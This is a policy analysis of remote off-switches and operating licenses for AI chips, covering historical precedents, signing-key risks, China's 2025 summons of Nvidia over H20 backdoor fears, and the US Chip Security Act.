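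Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, and its own license software for virtual machines stops most AI programs after a day without a license. But customers choose to buy that software and can use the chip without it, whereas they could not opt out of an off-switch required by law.

### How far the Clipper comparison holds

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed to encrypt telephone calls. The government introduced it in 1993. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, and they could combine the halves to listen in on a call when the law allowed it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the project had ended by 1996.

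Clipper let the government listen to calls without the caller knowing, and a thief with both halves of the key could have done the same. An operating license gives nobody access to the data on a chip, and the owner notices at once when the chip stops. Clipper also used a classified encryption method, which outside researchers could not examine at first. Petrie and Aarne want the flexHEG design to be open source so that outsiders can check it for hidden means of surveillance or control.

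Blaze's discovery helped users escape the government's control but did not let strangers take over that control, so it doesn't quite support the claim that an off-switch would help hackers. The closest equivalent for an AI chip would be a bypass that let users run the chip without its safeguard.

The comparison holds better for trust and sales. Splitting the key between two agencies of the same government did little to reassure people who distrusted that government, and customers had other ways to encrypt their calls. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips now have fewer alternatives, so they might accept conditions that telephone users rejected. The sellers' advantage will shrink as other countries' chips improve.

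### Machines that sellers have already disabled

In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN) reports that some of them traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely. The story relies on one unnamed contact, but DW reports that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also described the machines as remotely locked. The lock made the machines much less useful but did not prevent the theft. The thieves could still sell them for parts, and had reportedly found consultants to try to bypass the lock.

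Machine tool makers have used a similar lock for much longer to enforce export controls. Advanced machine tools can shape parts for nuclear weapons. According to Vernyi's *Machine Tools as WMDs*, Marubeni Citizen-Cincom began fitting relocation detectors to machines for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard on all new machines in 2007. If the owner moves the machine, it needs a new password from the manufacturer. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter procedure, in which an employee visits the site and the machine stays locked unless its position matches the one on record.

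DMG MORI equips all its machines this way, which is some evidence against Castro's prediction that customers would reject such controls. But a machine tool needs permission only when it moves, while a licensed chip might need it every week. The power to refuse also lies with the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers if it treats customers unfairly, whereas a government has less to lose commercially.

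The most valuable machines with a reported off-switch make advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites unnamed sources who said that the Dutch company ASML had reassured its government that it could remotely disable its machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* adds that both companies declined to comment, and that the machines, which cost more than €200 million each, soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. An invader who blocked the shut-off signal would therefore still lose the use of the machines, much as if a license had not been renewed.

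In February 2026, SpaceX cut off the Russian army's Starlink satellite terminals in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces also relied on Starlink. According to The Washington Times (2026), Ukrainian officials worked with the company on a list of approved terminals so that it could cut off only the Russian ones. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) reports that Russian units had to rely mainly on older means of communication for several days. Four days after the cutoff, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own satellites, although it was unclear how well they would replace Starlink.

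SpaceX withdrew a service and left the terminals intact, but an approved list works like a license system because any device not on it stops working. The Russian response also supports Castro's point about foreign competitors. Nobody could replace 100,000 advanced AI chips in four days, but a government that fears a cutoff can start building alternatives years in advance.

In the most ambiguous case, solar inverters (devices that convert the output of solar panels for household use) from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States in November 2024. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled them remotely. It said an automatic check on each device had found it unauthorized, because Deye does not allow distributors to sell uncertified models in the country. The owners had no easy way to tell whether a person had decided to stop their inverters. A license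 authority could exploit the same uncertainty by blaming an automatic rule when it refused a license for political reasons.

These cases show that sellers can build an off-switch and that some are willing to use it, but none involves a government using one to extract an unrelated concession.

### What a stolen key can do

Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, so the license authority's signing keys are the obvious target. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists forged licenses among the main risks to enforcement. A theft from Microsoft showed that a single stolen key can do serious damage.

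In 2023, a hacking group linked to China used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge access passes to email accounts. The group read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, whose department administers the export controls on AI chips. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open government and business accounts too. By the time of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained it.

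The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, after noticing unusual activity in a log it could see only because it had bought a premium service. A license authority might be even less likely to notice a theft of its keys. The hackers had to use Microsoft's servers, which recorded their activity, whereas a smuggled chip in an isolated data center would check a forged license itself without reporting to anyone.

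The authority would also struggle to cancel a stolen key. In Petrie's embedded design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so the chip would always accept licenses signed with the stolen key. In his firmware design, the manufacturer could send an update containing a new public key, but an owner using forged licenses would not install it. A stolen credential can remain useful even after it expires. After hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates in 2022, other criminals used them to sign malware. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows could still load the malware although the certificates had expired.

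Petrie proposes giving each batch of chips its own key, so that a stolen key affects only one batch. He wants to prevent misuse at the scale of 10,000 chips. To keep every batch smaller than that, the authority would need more than 2,000 keys for the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips. Separate keys would help little if the authority kept them all in the same vault.

Some of Petrie's backup designs give thieves another target, because the authority has to keep a copy of the secret it shares with each such circuit. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes a similar theft in 2011, when hackers took secret keys behind the SecurID login codes of RSA, a security company with tens of millions of users. Mixing several designs protects against a flaw in one form of cryptography, but gives the authority more secrets to guard.

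### Turning the tamper response against its owner

No outside message can trigger the tamper response in the flexHEG design, so a saboteur would have to disturb the building's power or cooling, or hide a trigger in the design before production.

Besides destroying hardware, such an attack could make an innocent rival look guilty if inspectors treat a tamper response as a sign of cheating. The rival would then have to prove that an outsider caused the damage, perhaps by revealing details of a secret data center. This is another reason not to punish an owner just because its chips have disabled themselves.

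A public design makes it harder to hide a trigger, but not impossible. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the NSA weakened a published American standard for generating random numbers. They think engineers from rival countries should design the sensitive parts together and justify every choice. This matters most for the enclosure, because physical protection is a less mature science than cryptography and harder to verify mathematically.

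If the two blocs can't work together, each could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then have a motive to make the enclosures strong, but also an opportunity to hide a trigger in them. Aarne and Petrie would reduce that risk by keeping the designers away from the finished machines. They would not have each bloc build the processor that enforces the rules on the other's chips, because the builder could hide a flaw in the license check and use it to restrict those chips.

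Their alternative is to put two of these processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the processors' results disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly free its own chips from the rules, but either could stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

### How many signatures a renewal should need

Keeping copies of a key in several places protects against losing it to fire or sabotage, but every full copy gives thieves another chance to steal it. Suppose an authority keeps five copies, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent.

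Shared control reduces both risks. Each of *n* keyholders has a separate key, and a chip accepts a license only if at least *k* of them have signed it. A thief would need *k* keys to forge a license. Shutting a chip down takes refusals from *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders, which leaves fewer than *k* who can sign. A saboteur would have to destroy or block that many keys.

Now suppose there are five keyholders and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time. If all five have to sign, renewal fails whenever at least one is missing, which is about 4.9 percent of the time. If three are enough, renewal fails only when three or more are missing:

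10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or 0.001 percent.

With weekly renewals, the first rule would fail two or three times a year and the second about once in 2,000 years. The last column of the table assumes that each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year.

| Signatures required, out of five | Refusals that stop a chip | Chance that a renewal fails | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year |
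|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.00000001% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.000005% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.000005% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |

The number of keys a thief needs and the number of refusals needed to stop a chip add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the total number of keys, so requiring an additional signature makes it harder to steal enough keys but easier to shut down the chip. Requiring three of five signatures is a sensible compromise if both dangers are equally serious.

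These probabilities are too optimistic if one event can affect several keyholders. They might all store their keys in the same model of security device, or a war might cut several of them off. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that one event would disable three keyholders at once, renewals would fail about a hundred times as often as the table shows for three of five.

Governments that refuse for political reasons are even less independent. With three of five signatures, any alliance of three can license its own chips and stop everyone else's, while the other two governments can do neither. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules for similar reasons, because a majority could write rules that slow down one country's chips. (They say a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a change, but it needs one more.)

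A veto over renewals would be more dangerous than a veto over rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has secretly found a bypass for its own chips. By refusing to sign renewals, it could disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running. The veto would work the same way for a more sympathetic purpose they mention, in which a group of states holds out for a fairer share of AI's benefits or for stricter safety rules.

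### A signatory can license itself

The first row of the table is Aarne and Petrie's safeguard against abuse, which lets any one of several major states license a chip. Each of these states can always license its own chips, so the sanction can never affect it. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to stop smugglers or terrorists, but it exempts the states that a treaty between the major AI powers is meant to bind. The rule is also the weakest against theft, because a thief needs only one key and can target the most careless keyholder.

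The treaty could exclude a state's own signature for chips on its territory. With five signatories, a state would then need at least one of the other four to sign. With only two, each would need its rival's permission to run its chips. Either could shut down the other's chips, and the other could retaliate within days. The threat of retaliation might deter both, but an unrelated dispute could also stop AI development and services in both countries. A baseline mode would limit the damage.

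If signatories keep the power to license themselves, they could at least make its use visible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that states should be able to prove to one another which licenses they have issued. Proving that a state has not issued a license is harder. For updates to the rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state could keep its signing key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers every signature. The same method might work for licenses. An unexplained gap in the sequence would suggest that the state had secretly licensed chips it claimed to have lost. Other governments would then have evidence of a violation, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

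## China's 2025 objections to Nvidia's H20

In July 2025, Chinese regulators demanded that Nvidia explain whether anyone abroad could track or shut down the H20, a chip it made for China. Nobody has shown that anyone could. But the episode is the best evidence so far of how a large buyer behaves when it suspects that a rival government wants a remote off-switch.

### A chip designed around export controls

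Nvidia developed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States tightened its export controls in late 2023, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The chip is a cut-down version of the H100, with about a fifth of the H100's computing power by one Chinese estimate. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 amid rising trade tensions, then lifted the ban in July.

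The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, sees the reversal of the ban as an attempt to keep China dependent on American AI technology, and thinks it clashes with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described the H20 as not advanced and said that selling it could curb the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Chinese commentators became more skeptical of the chip, and China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the ban to end. The United States also wanted 15 percent of the proceeds as an export fee, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

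Nvidia had a lot to gain from the reopening, since China had accounted for $17 billion, or 13 percent, of its sales in the previous fiscal year. In the last week of July, Reuters reported that the company had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

### The summons

On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors, hidden ways for the manufacturer to gain access or control. It suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese chips and operating systems. Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

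The CAC's public notice, which Geopolitechs translated, began by asserting that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It gave two grounds. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already "mature". The CAC named neither the lawmakers nor the experts. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20s sold in China and to hand over supporting documents.

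The notice cited three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and the protection of personal information. Each allows officials who find a significant risk to summon a company and require it to fix the problem. A summons is not normally a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for the relevant violations at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious for Nvidia than a summons. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and failed the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of the company. Officials did not mention a review when they summoned Nvidia, but its large customers would have known what had happened to Micron.

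The same day, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press in a statement that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). On August 5, Nvidia published the blog post in which its security chief extended the denial to all its graphics processors and argued against ever adding an off-switch.

### From questions to advice not to buy

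After Nvidia's denial, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted an opinion piece on WeChat titled "How Can We Trust You, Nvidia?" According to The Daily Signal, the piece challenged the company to produce credible evidence.

On August 10, Yuyuantiantan, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published *Yuyuan Tan* (2025), which describes several ways a manufacturer could give a chip like the H20 an off-switch. The power circuitry could cut the supply after a set number of hours, the start-up program could run only with authorization, or an update to Nvidia's CUDA software could carry a shutdown instruction. The article also notes that Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively in China, so a switch in that model would cause no collateral damage elsewhere. It concludes that the H20 is neither safe, nor advanced, nor energy-efficient, and that consumers are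 free not to buy it.

Officials had already sent private notices to a range of companies over several weeks, discouraging them from using the H20, according to people cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

The clearest public sign of an effect on orders came from Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies. Tencent said it had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s, citing efficient software and Chinese chips as alternatives, according to an August 18 item in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), a digest of the Chinese technology press. The statement is weak evidence about demand, because a company that officials had just advised against buying the H20 would have had good reason to say this even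 if it wanted the chips.

Four days later Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, visited TSMC in Taiwan. It was three weeks after the summons, and 300,000 H20s were reportedly on order. Huang said publicly that he was talking to the US government about a successor to the H20 for China and that the decision was Washington's. DW's *黄仁勋闪访台积电 称新款芯片出口中国将由华盛顿定夺* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing a more powerful chip, provisionally called the B30A.

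### The H200 and the halt of November 2026

The United States soon offered China something better than the H20. On December 8, 2025, it agreed to exports of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The formal approval in January 2026 required an outside laboratory to test the chips and capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers, according to Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*

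Beijing then became the main obstacle. Reports differ on how many H200s it was willing to admit. Wang and Delach put the number at 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in early 2026, while The Information reported in July that total approvals might stay below 200,000. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is about 3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's frontier AI chips. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each.

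On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related licensed products in the quarter ending October 25, but was no longer shipping them. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips piling up in Hong Kong may explain the halt.

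Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker model that American rules allow. The orders had a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### What the American experts had said

The CAC's claim that American experts had called both technologies mature is right only about chip tracking. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) connects the summons to a bill by the US congressman Bill Foster and to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published the week before. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed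 agreed, according to *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

The CAC's wording about tracking probably came from that interview. Foster also wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up if their owners lacked the proper export license, which is a form of remote disabling. But nobody in the article called remote shutdown mature. Reuters described blocking startup as technically harder than tracking, and Foster said only that it was time for detailed discussions with chipmakers about how to do it.

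Yuyuantiantan also cited the 2024 CNAS report that proposed operating licenses. CNAS had written that many chips, including leading AI chips, already had much of the necessary functionality. But it added that current AI chips had only some parts of its proposed design, and that leading firms would need at least 18 months to make them secure enough. Yuyuantiantan omitted these caveats and told readers that most of the functions were already in Nvidia's chips, with some not yet activated.

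Both American sources discussed Nvidia's chips or AI chips in general and what the industry could build with them. Neither reported that the H20 could track its owner or shut down on command. In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement the tracking measures in his bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, the CAC was right that tracking was feasible, but the account does not show that the H20 had this capability.

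The CNAS report would still have given Chinese officials cause for concern. It suggested using firmware updates to put early operating licenses on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. It also suggested rewarding chipmakers that developed such features with better access to export markets, including easier sales to lower-risk customers in China. Yuyuantiantan pointed to this proposal and treated the decision to let the H20 back into China as suspicious in itself. The suspicion would be justified if Nvidia had agreed to develop such features in exchange for market access, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

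Operating licenses would also have been hard to hide, since owners have to keep renewing them. Chinese companies had been running H20s since before the April ban, with no reports of having to renew a license. The suspicion therefore depends on a secret mechanism, which CNAS had said its approach did not require.

Yuyuantiantan's simplest example of a secret mechanism was a timer that shuts the chip down after 500 hours of use, or about 21 days of continuous running. An H20 running continuously since the April ban would have passed 500 hours in May, so this particular timer could not have been in those chips. The same reasoning cannot rule out a longer timer or one in a later batch.

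### No published finding

The CAC has not published test results, firmware analysis or any other technical finding that an H20 contains a tracker or an off-switch. Yuyuantiantan quoted a security expert at Qianxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, who said a manufacturer could add a disabling circuit fairly easily during production, though at considerable cost. The expert did not claim to have found one. CTILS's *Experts* (2025) quotes Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee of China's industry ministry, who defended the summons but discussed the chips' backdoor risks as a hypothetical.

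Security specialists outside China had little to examine. A week after the summons, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier relayed the accusation on his blog in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). He quoted a news report and did not say whether he thought the accusation was true. His summary, that China had accused Nvidia of inserting a backdoor, is stronger than the CAC's notice, which asked the company to explain a risk.

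The lack of a finding doesn't show that the H20 has no backdoor either. The CAC had in effect asked Nvidia to prove a negative, as the German technology site heise points out in *"Sophisticated" backdoors*. Engineers can run a chip for years without triggering a hidden circuit, and they can't check its circuits against the design, because Nvidia keeps it secret. Even a complete examination would be valid only until the next firmware update, because Nvidia signs the firmware and could add a license check. An owner could refuse the update, but would then miss its security fixes.

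On the public evidence, Nvidia's denial is more plausible than the accusation, but the Chinese government had no good way to check it.

### Security, bargaining or protection

One explanation for the summons is that Chinese officials were worried about backdoors, as they said. The Ministry of State Security had issued its general warning before the CAC acted, an American legislator had publicly proposed stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, and the private advice to companies was strictest where a shutdown would do the most harm to the state. A government might act this way if it thought a backdoor was unlikely but would be very harmful. However, a worry about backdoors does not explain why state media also complained about the H20's energy efficiency.

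Others saw the summons as a move in the trade negotiations. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, notes that it came days after American and Chinese negotiators had met in Stockholm and two weeks after the H20 ban ended. The timing is suggestive, but the CAC would also have had little reason to act on H20 sales while Washington was blocking them. Later events count against bargaining as the main motive. If Beijing had wanted a better chip, it could have accepted the H200, which Washington approved in December. Instead, it restricted imports of that chip for most of a year. It may have been bargaining for something else, such as an end to the tracking proposals, but there is no public evidence of such an offer.

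The third explanation, that Beijing wanted to protect a market for Chinese chipmakers, best fits the later record. According to Wang and Delach, Beijing considered requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order, and is subsidizing its chip industry with as much as $70 billion. The Information reported that officials would allow limited H200 purchases for training models but wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). This is roughly the policy a protectionist would choose, since Chinese chips can't yet match the H200 for training.

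But security could also justify the same line. Switching off a company's training chips would delay its next model, while switching off the chips that run its current models would immediately cut off service to its customers. Chinese officials could act on both motives, since both recommended the same policy, and a suspected backdoor was a much better public argument for buying Chinese chips than an appeal to support less capable products.

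The boom in Chinese chips had also begun before the summons. On August 27, less than a month after the CAC's summons, Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported revenue growth of more than 4,000 percent. The summons can't have caused much of that growth, but it may have helped sustain it by making the return of the H20 less attractive.

### How a possible switch differs from a ban

The American proposals that alarmed Beijing had become milder by the time of the summons. The bill that Foster and seven colleagues introduced on May 15 required location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches. The AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification in its passage on enforcing export controls.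 The CAC still asked about remote shutdown, because the narrower bill did not reassure Beijing after a legislator had said publicly that he wanted to stop chips from starting up.

It is hard to say how much of the lost trust is due to the off-switch. Chinese companies had already learned from the April ban that American policy could change without warning, and Wang and Delach treat that experience as the clearest reason for Chinese hesitation over the H200. They list backdoor fears as a separate argument, alongside worries that imports would crowd out Chinese chips and that CUDA would make switching suppliers later expensive.

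An off-switch would make dependence on American chips riskier than a sales ban does, because the decision that ends new deliveries could also disable chips that buyers already own. When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese companies could keep using the H20s they had. Buyers who fear a ban can therefore protect themselves by stockpiling, which increases sales for a while. Stockpiling would not protect them from an off-switch, so they would have to buy from another supplier or insist on a share of control over the switch.

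Castro had warned of this effect in 2024, and the H20 affair supports his warning for the Chinese state, but much less for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. People who pay these prices would be among the first to be denied license renewals by an American authority, and they evidently don't expect their servers to stop working soon.

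The effect of suspicion on a chipmaker's sales therefore depends on who decides what to buy and what other chips are available. A company that needs to train a model this year will accept some risk of a shutdown if no other chip is as good. A government planning for the next decade may prefer a worse chip that it controls, and it can overrule the company. As Chinese chips improve, companies will have less reason to object to being overruled.

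The CAC's distrust matters more than Nvidia's lost sales for the international agreements that many advocates of remote disabling have in mind. If Beijing would not accept Nvidia's word that the H20 had no off-switch, it is very unlikely to accept chips with an acknowledged off-switch whose keys Washington holds. For the same reason, Washington would presumably refuse chips that Beijing could disable.

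Sharing the signing keys would address only part of this objection, because each government would also want assurance that the other had not hidden another switch besides the agreed one. Nvidia could offer the CAC little more than a denial that its chips had hidden switches, since it designs them in secret and signs their firmware itself. An agreement would need something like the open designs and joint inspections that Aarne and Petrie propose. Nobody has publicly offered China a switch on those terms, so the H20 affair does not show whether China would accept one.

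## What American law and current chips provide for

As of early December 2026, no American law requires AI chips to have an off-switch, and no chipmaker is publicly known to sell an AI chip that someone else can disable remotely. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, but that bill is about finding smuggled chips and would leave officials to decide what to do about them.

### From the first draft to the defense bill

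Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with Foster and other colleagues. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips and a year to assess additional mechanisms that might "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which warned that the bill could create new security holes, took these mechanisms to include features that slow a chip down or shut it off. The first version did not require an off-switch, but officials would probably have had to study one.

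Later drafts were milder. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* allowed two years for the assessment and replaced "additional mechanisms" with "enhancements" to the existing ones. On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains.

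Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had been the last obstacle in the negotiations. On December 3 he endorsed adding the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that the combined text might appear within days. Neither chamber had yet held a final vote on it. The text could still change, since Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the 2025 defense bill. The June amendment is the best available guide to what the law would contain.

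One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress is still relying on an ordinary sales ban to keep the best chips out of China.

### What counts as a security mechanism

The central term in the bill is "chip security mechanism". Under the text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, it could be any of the following:

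- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or from another organization the Commerce Department trusts
- location verification using timed signals to a trusted server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country

The bill calls the statements "attestations", but they come from the company and involve no signature from the chip. If the department accepted audits or statements, a company could comply with the law without changing its chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". If inspectors announce their visits well in advance, an owner has time to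 hide the evidence.

The requirement would apply to data center AI chips when someone exports them or transfers them between or within foreign countries. It would not apply to chips in the United States, or to chips already abroad that stay with the same owner in the same place. The commerce secretary could waive the requirement if it put American companies at an undue disadvantage, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

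| Deadline in the June amendment | What the Commerce Department does | Date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Proposes rules | September 2027 |
| One year | Issues final rules and requires mechanisms on exported chips | December 2027 |
| Two years | Completes its first assessment of enhancements | December 2028 |
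| Two years after that assessment | Reaches the end of its time to require enhancements, if it chooses to | December 2030 |

Rehman calculates that enhanced mechanisms could be about four years away. She notes that the May 2025 draft would have forced the secretary to require suitable enhancements, whereas the later text only lets the secretary do so.

### Why detection ends in a report

Suppose a chip approved for Malaysia fails its location check. The version the House committee approved in March required the final rules to include a duty to report this to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Under the June amendment, the rules "may include" such a duty. BIS could then investigate and use its existing powers against the people responsible. The chip would keep working in the meantime, and officials would face the same decisions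 as in any other smuggling case.

The amendment also states that nothing in the section directs the secretary to require features that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing restricts a device to an approved area.) This wording is broad enough to cover every form of disabling, since license expiry, throttling and tamper responses all hinder functionality.

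The June wording does not order an off-switch, but it also does not forbid the secretary to require one. Supporters have nevertheless presented it as a guarantee. *Action Alert* (2026), which the Washington advocacy group FDD Action sent to lawmakers the day before the committee vote, said that required mechanisms would not affect how chips work.

A future secretary who wanted an off-switch might rely on the provision on enhancements. The assessment must cover ways of preventing tampering and any other method the secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. An operating license is such a method. But the stated purpose of the enhancements has narrowed since 2025, from preventing and hindering unauthorized use to detecting illegal diversion. Legislators who supported the bill because it did not change how chips function would also object. A court would probably find it more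 natural to read the provision as limited to detection, but a foreign buyer could not be sure of that.

### What a shutdown would require

Even without the clause about kill switches, a failed location check would disable a chip only if the chip had a license check in its firmware or some other way to stop working. Someone would also have to hold the signing keys, and the bill does not create a license authority. Such an authority would need a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which the bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep.

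Officials would also have to decide which failed checks justify a refusal. The 2025 draft required exporters to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The June amendment has a lower threshold, because a report could be due whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and a broken network connection might be enough. If a million exported chips were each checked once a week, and one check in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, there would be 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year. BIS could handle these as reports, especially since the rules must allow companies a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. But if each failure stopped a chip at once, honest owners would lose the use of their chips, so a law that led to shutdowns would need a higher standard of evidence than one that leads to reports.

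Chipmakers could also adopt operating licenses voluntarily. The department's first report to Congress would include any recommendations for looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The department suggested this bargain in 2023, and the June text would not stop a company from adding an off-switch to win permission for a sale. But Nvidia has publicly argued against building an off-switch, and customers who can buy chips without one would have little reason to accept it.

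### The dispute over tracking

Much of the chip industry opposed even the tracking requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and that most of that pressure came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. She gives no evidence, but the deadlines did move in the industry's favor.

The objection about feasibility seems weaker than it once did. Nvidia now requires some customers to use software that verifies where their chips are. This is consistent with the private assurance that Foster described in the interview Newsroom America summarized. But neither the requirement nor the assurance is evidence that Nvidia thinks a secure off-switch would be feasible.

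The security objection depends more on the mechanism. An audit adds no new way into a chip, while location software adds code that someone could exploit, and an off-switch adds code that can stop the machine. The June amendment would partly address this by requiring the department to analyze whether enhanced mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities and to estimate the cost of circumventing them at scale. The cost estimate would be useful for judging any form of remote disabling, as the public estimates so far are rough.

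### What Nvidia's software can do

Nvidia announced a monitoring service for data centers in late 2025 and now sells it as Fleet Intelligence. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends readings from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The service lists the customer's chips, warns of faults, and uses attestation to check the chips' integrity, according to Nvidia's introduction for developers.

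NVIDIA's location verification service cannot disable a chip. When NVIDIA announced the service, it described the data as read-only and said the software could not change a chip's configuration or operation. The company also repeated to Reuters its denial that anyone can disable its GPUs remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. TechSpot concludes that NVIDIA could see one of its chips in a forbidden region but would have no technical way to deactivate it.

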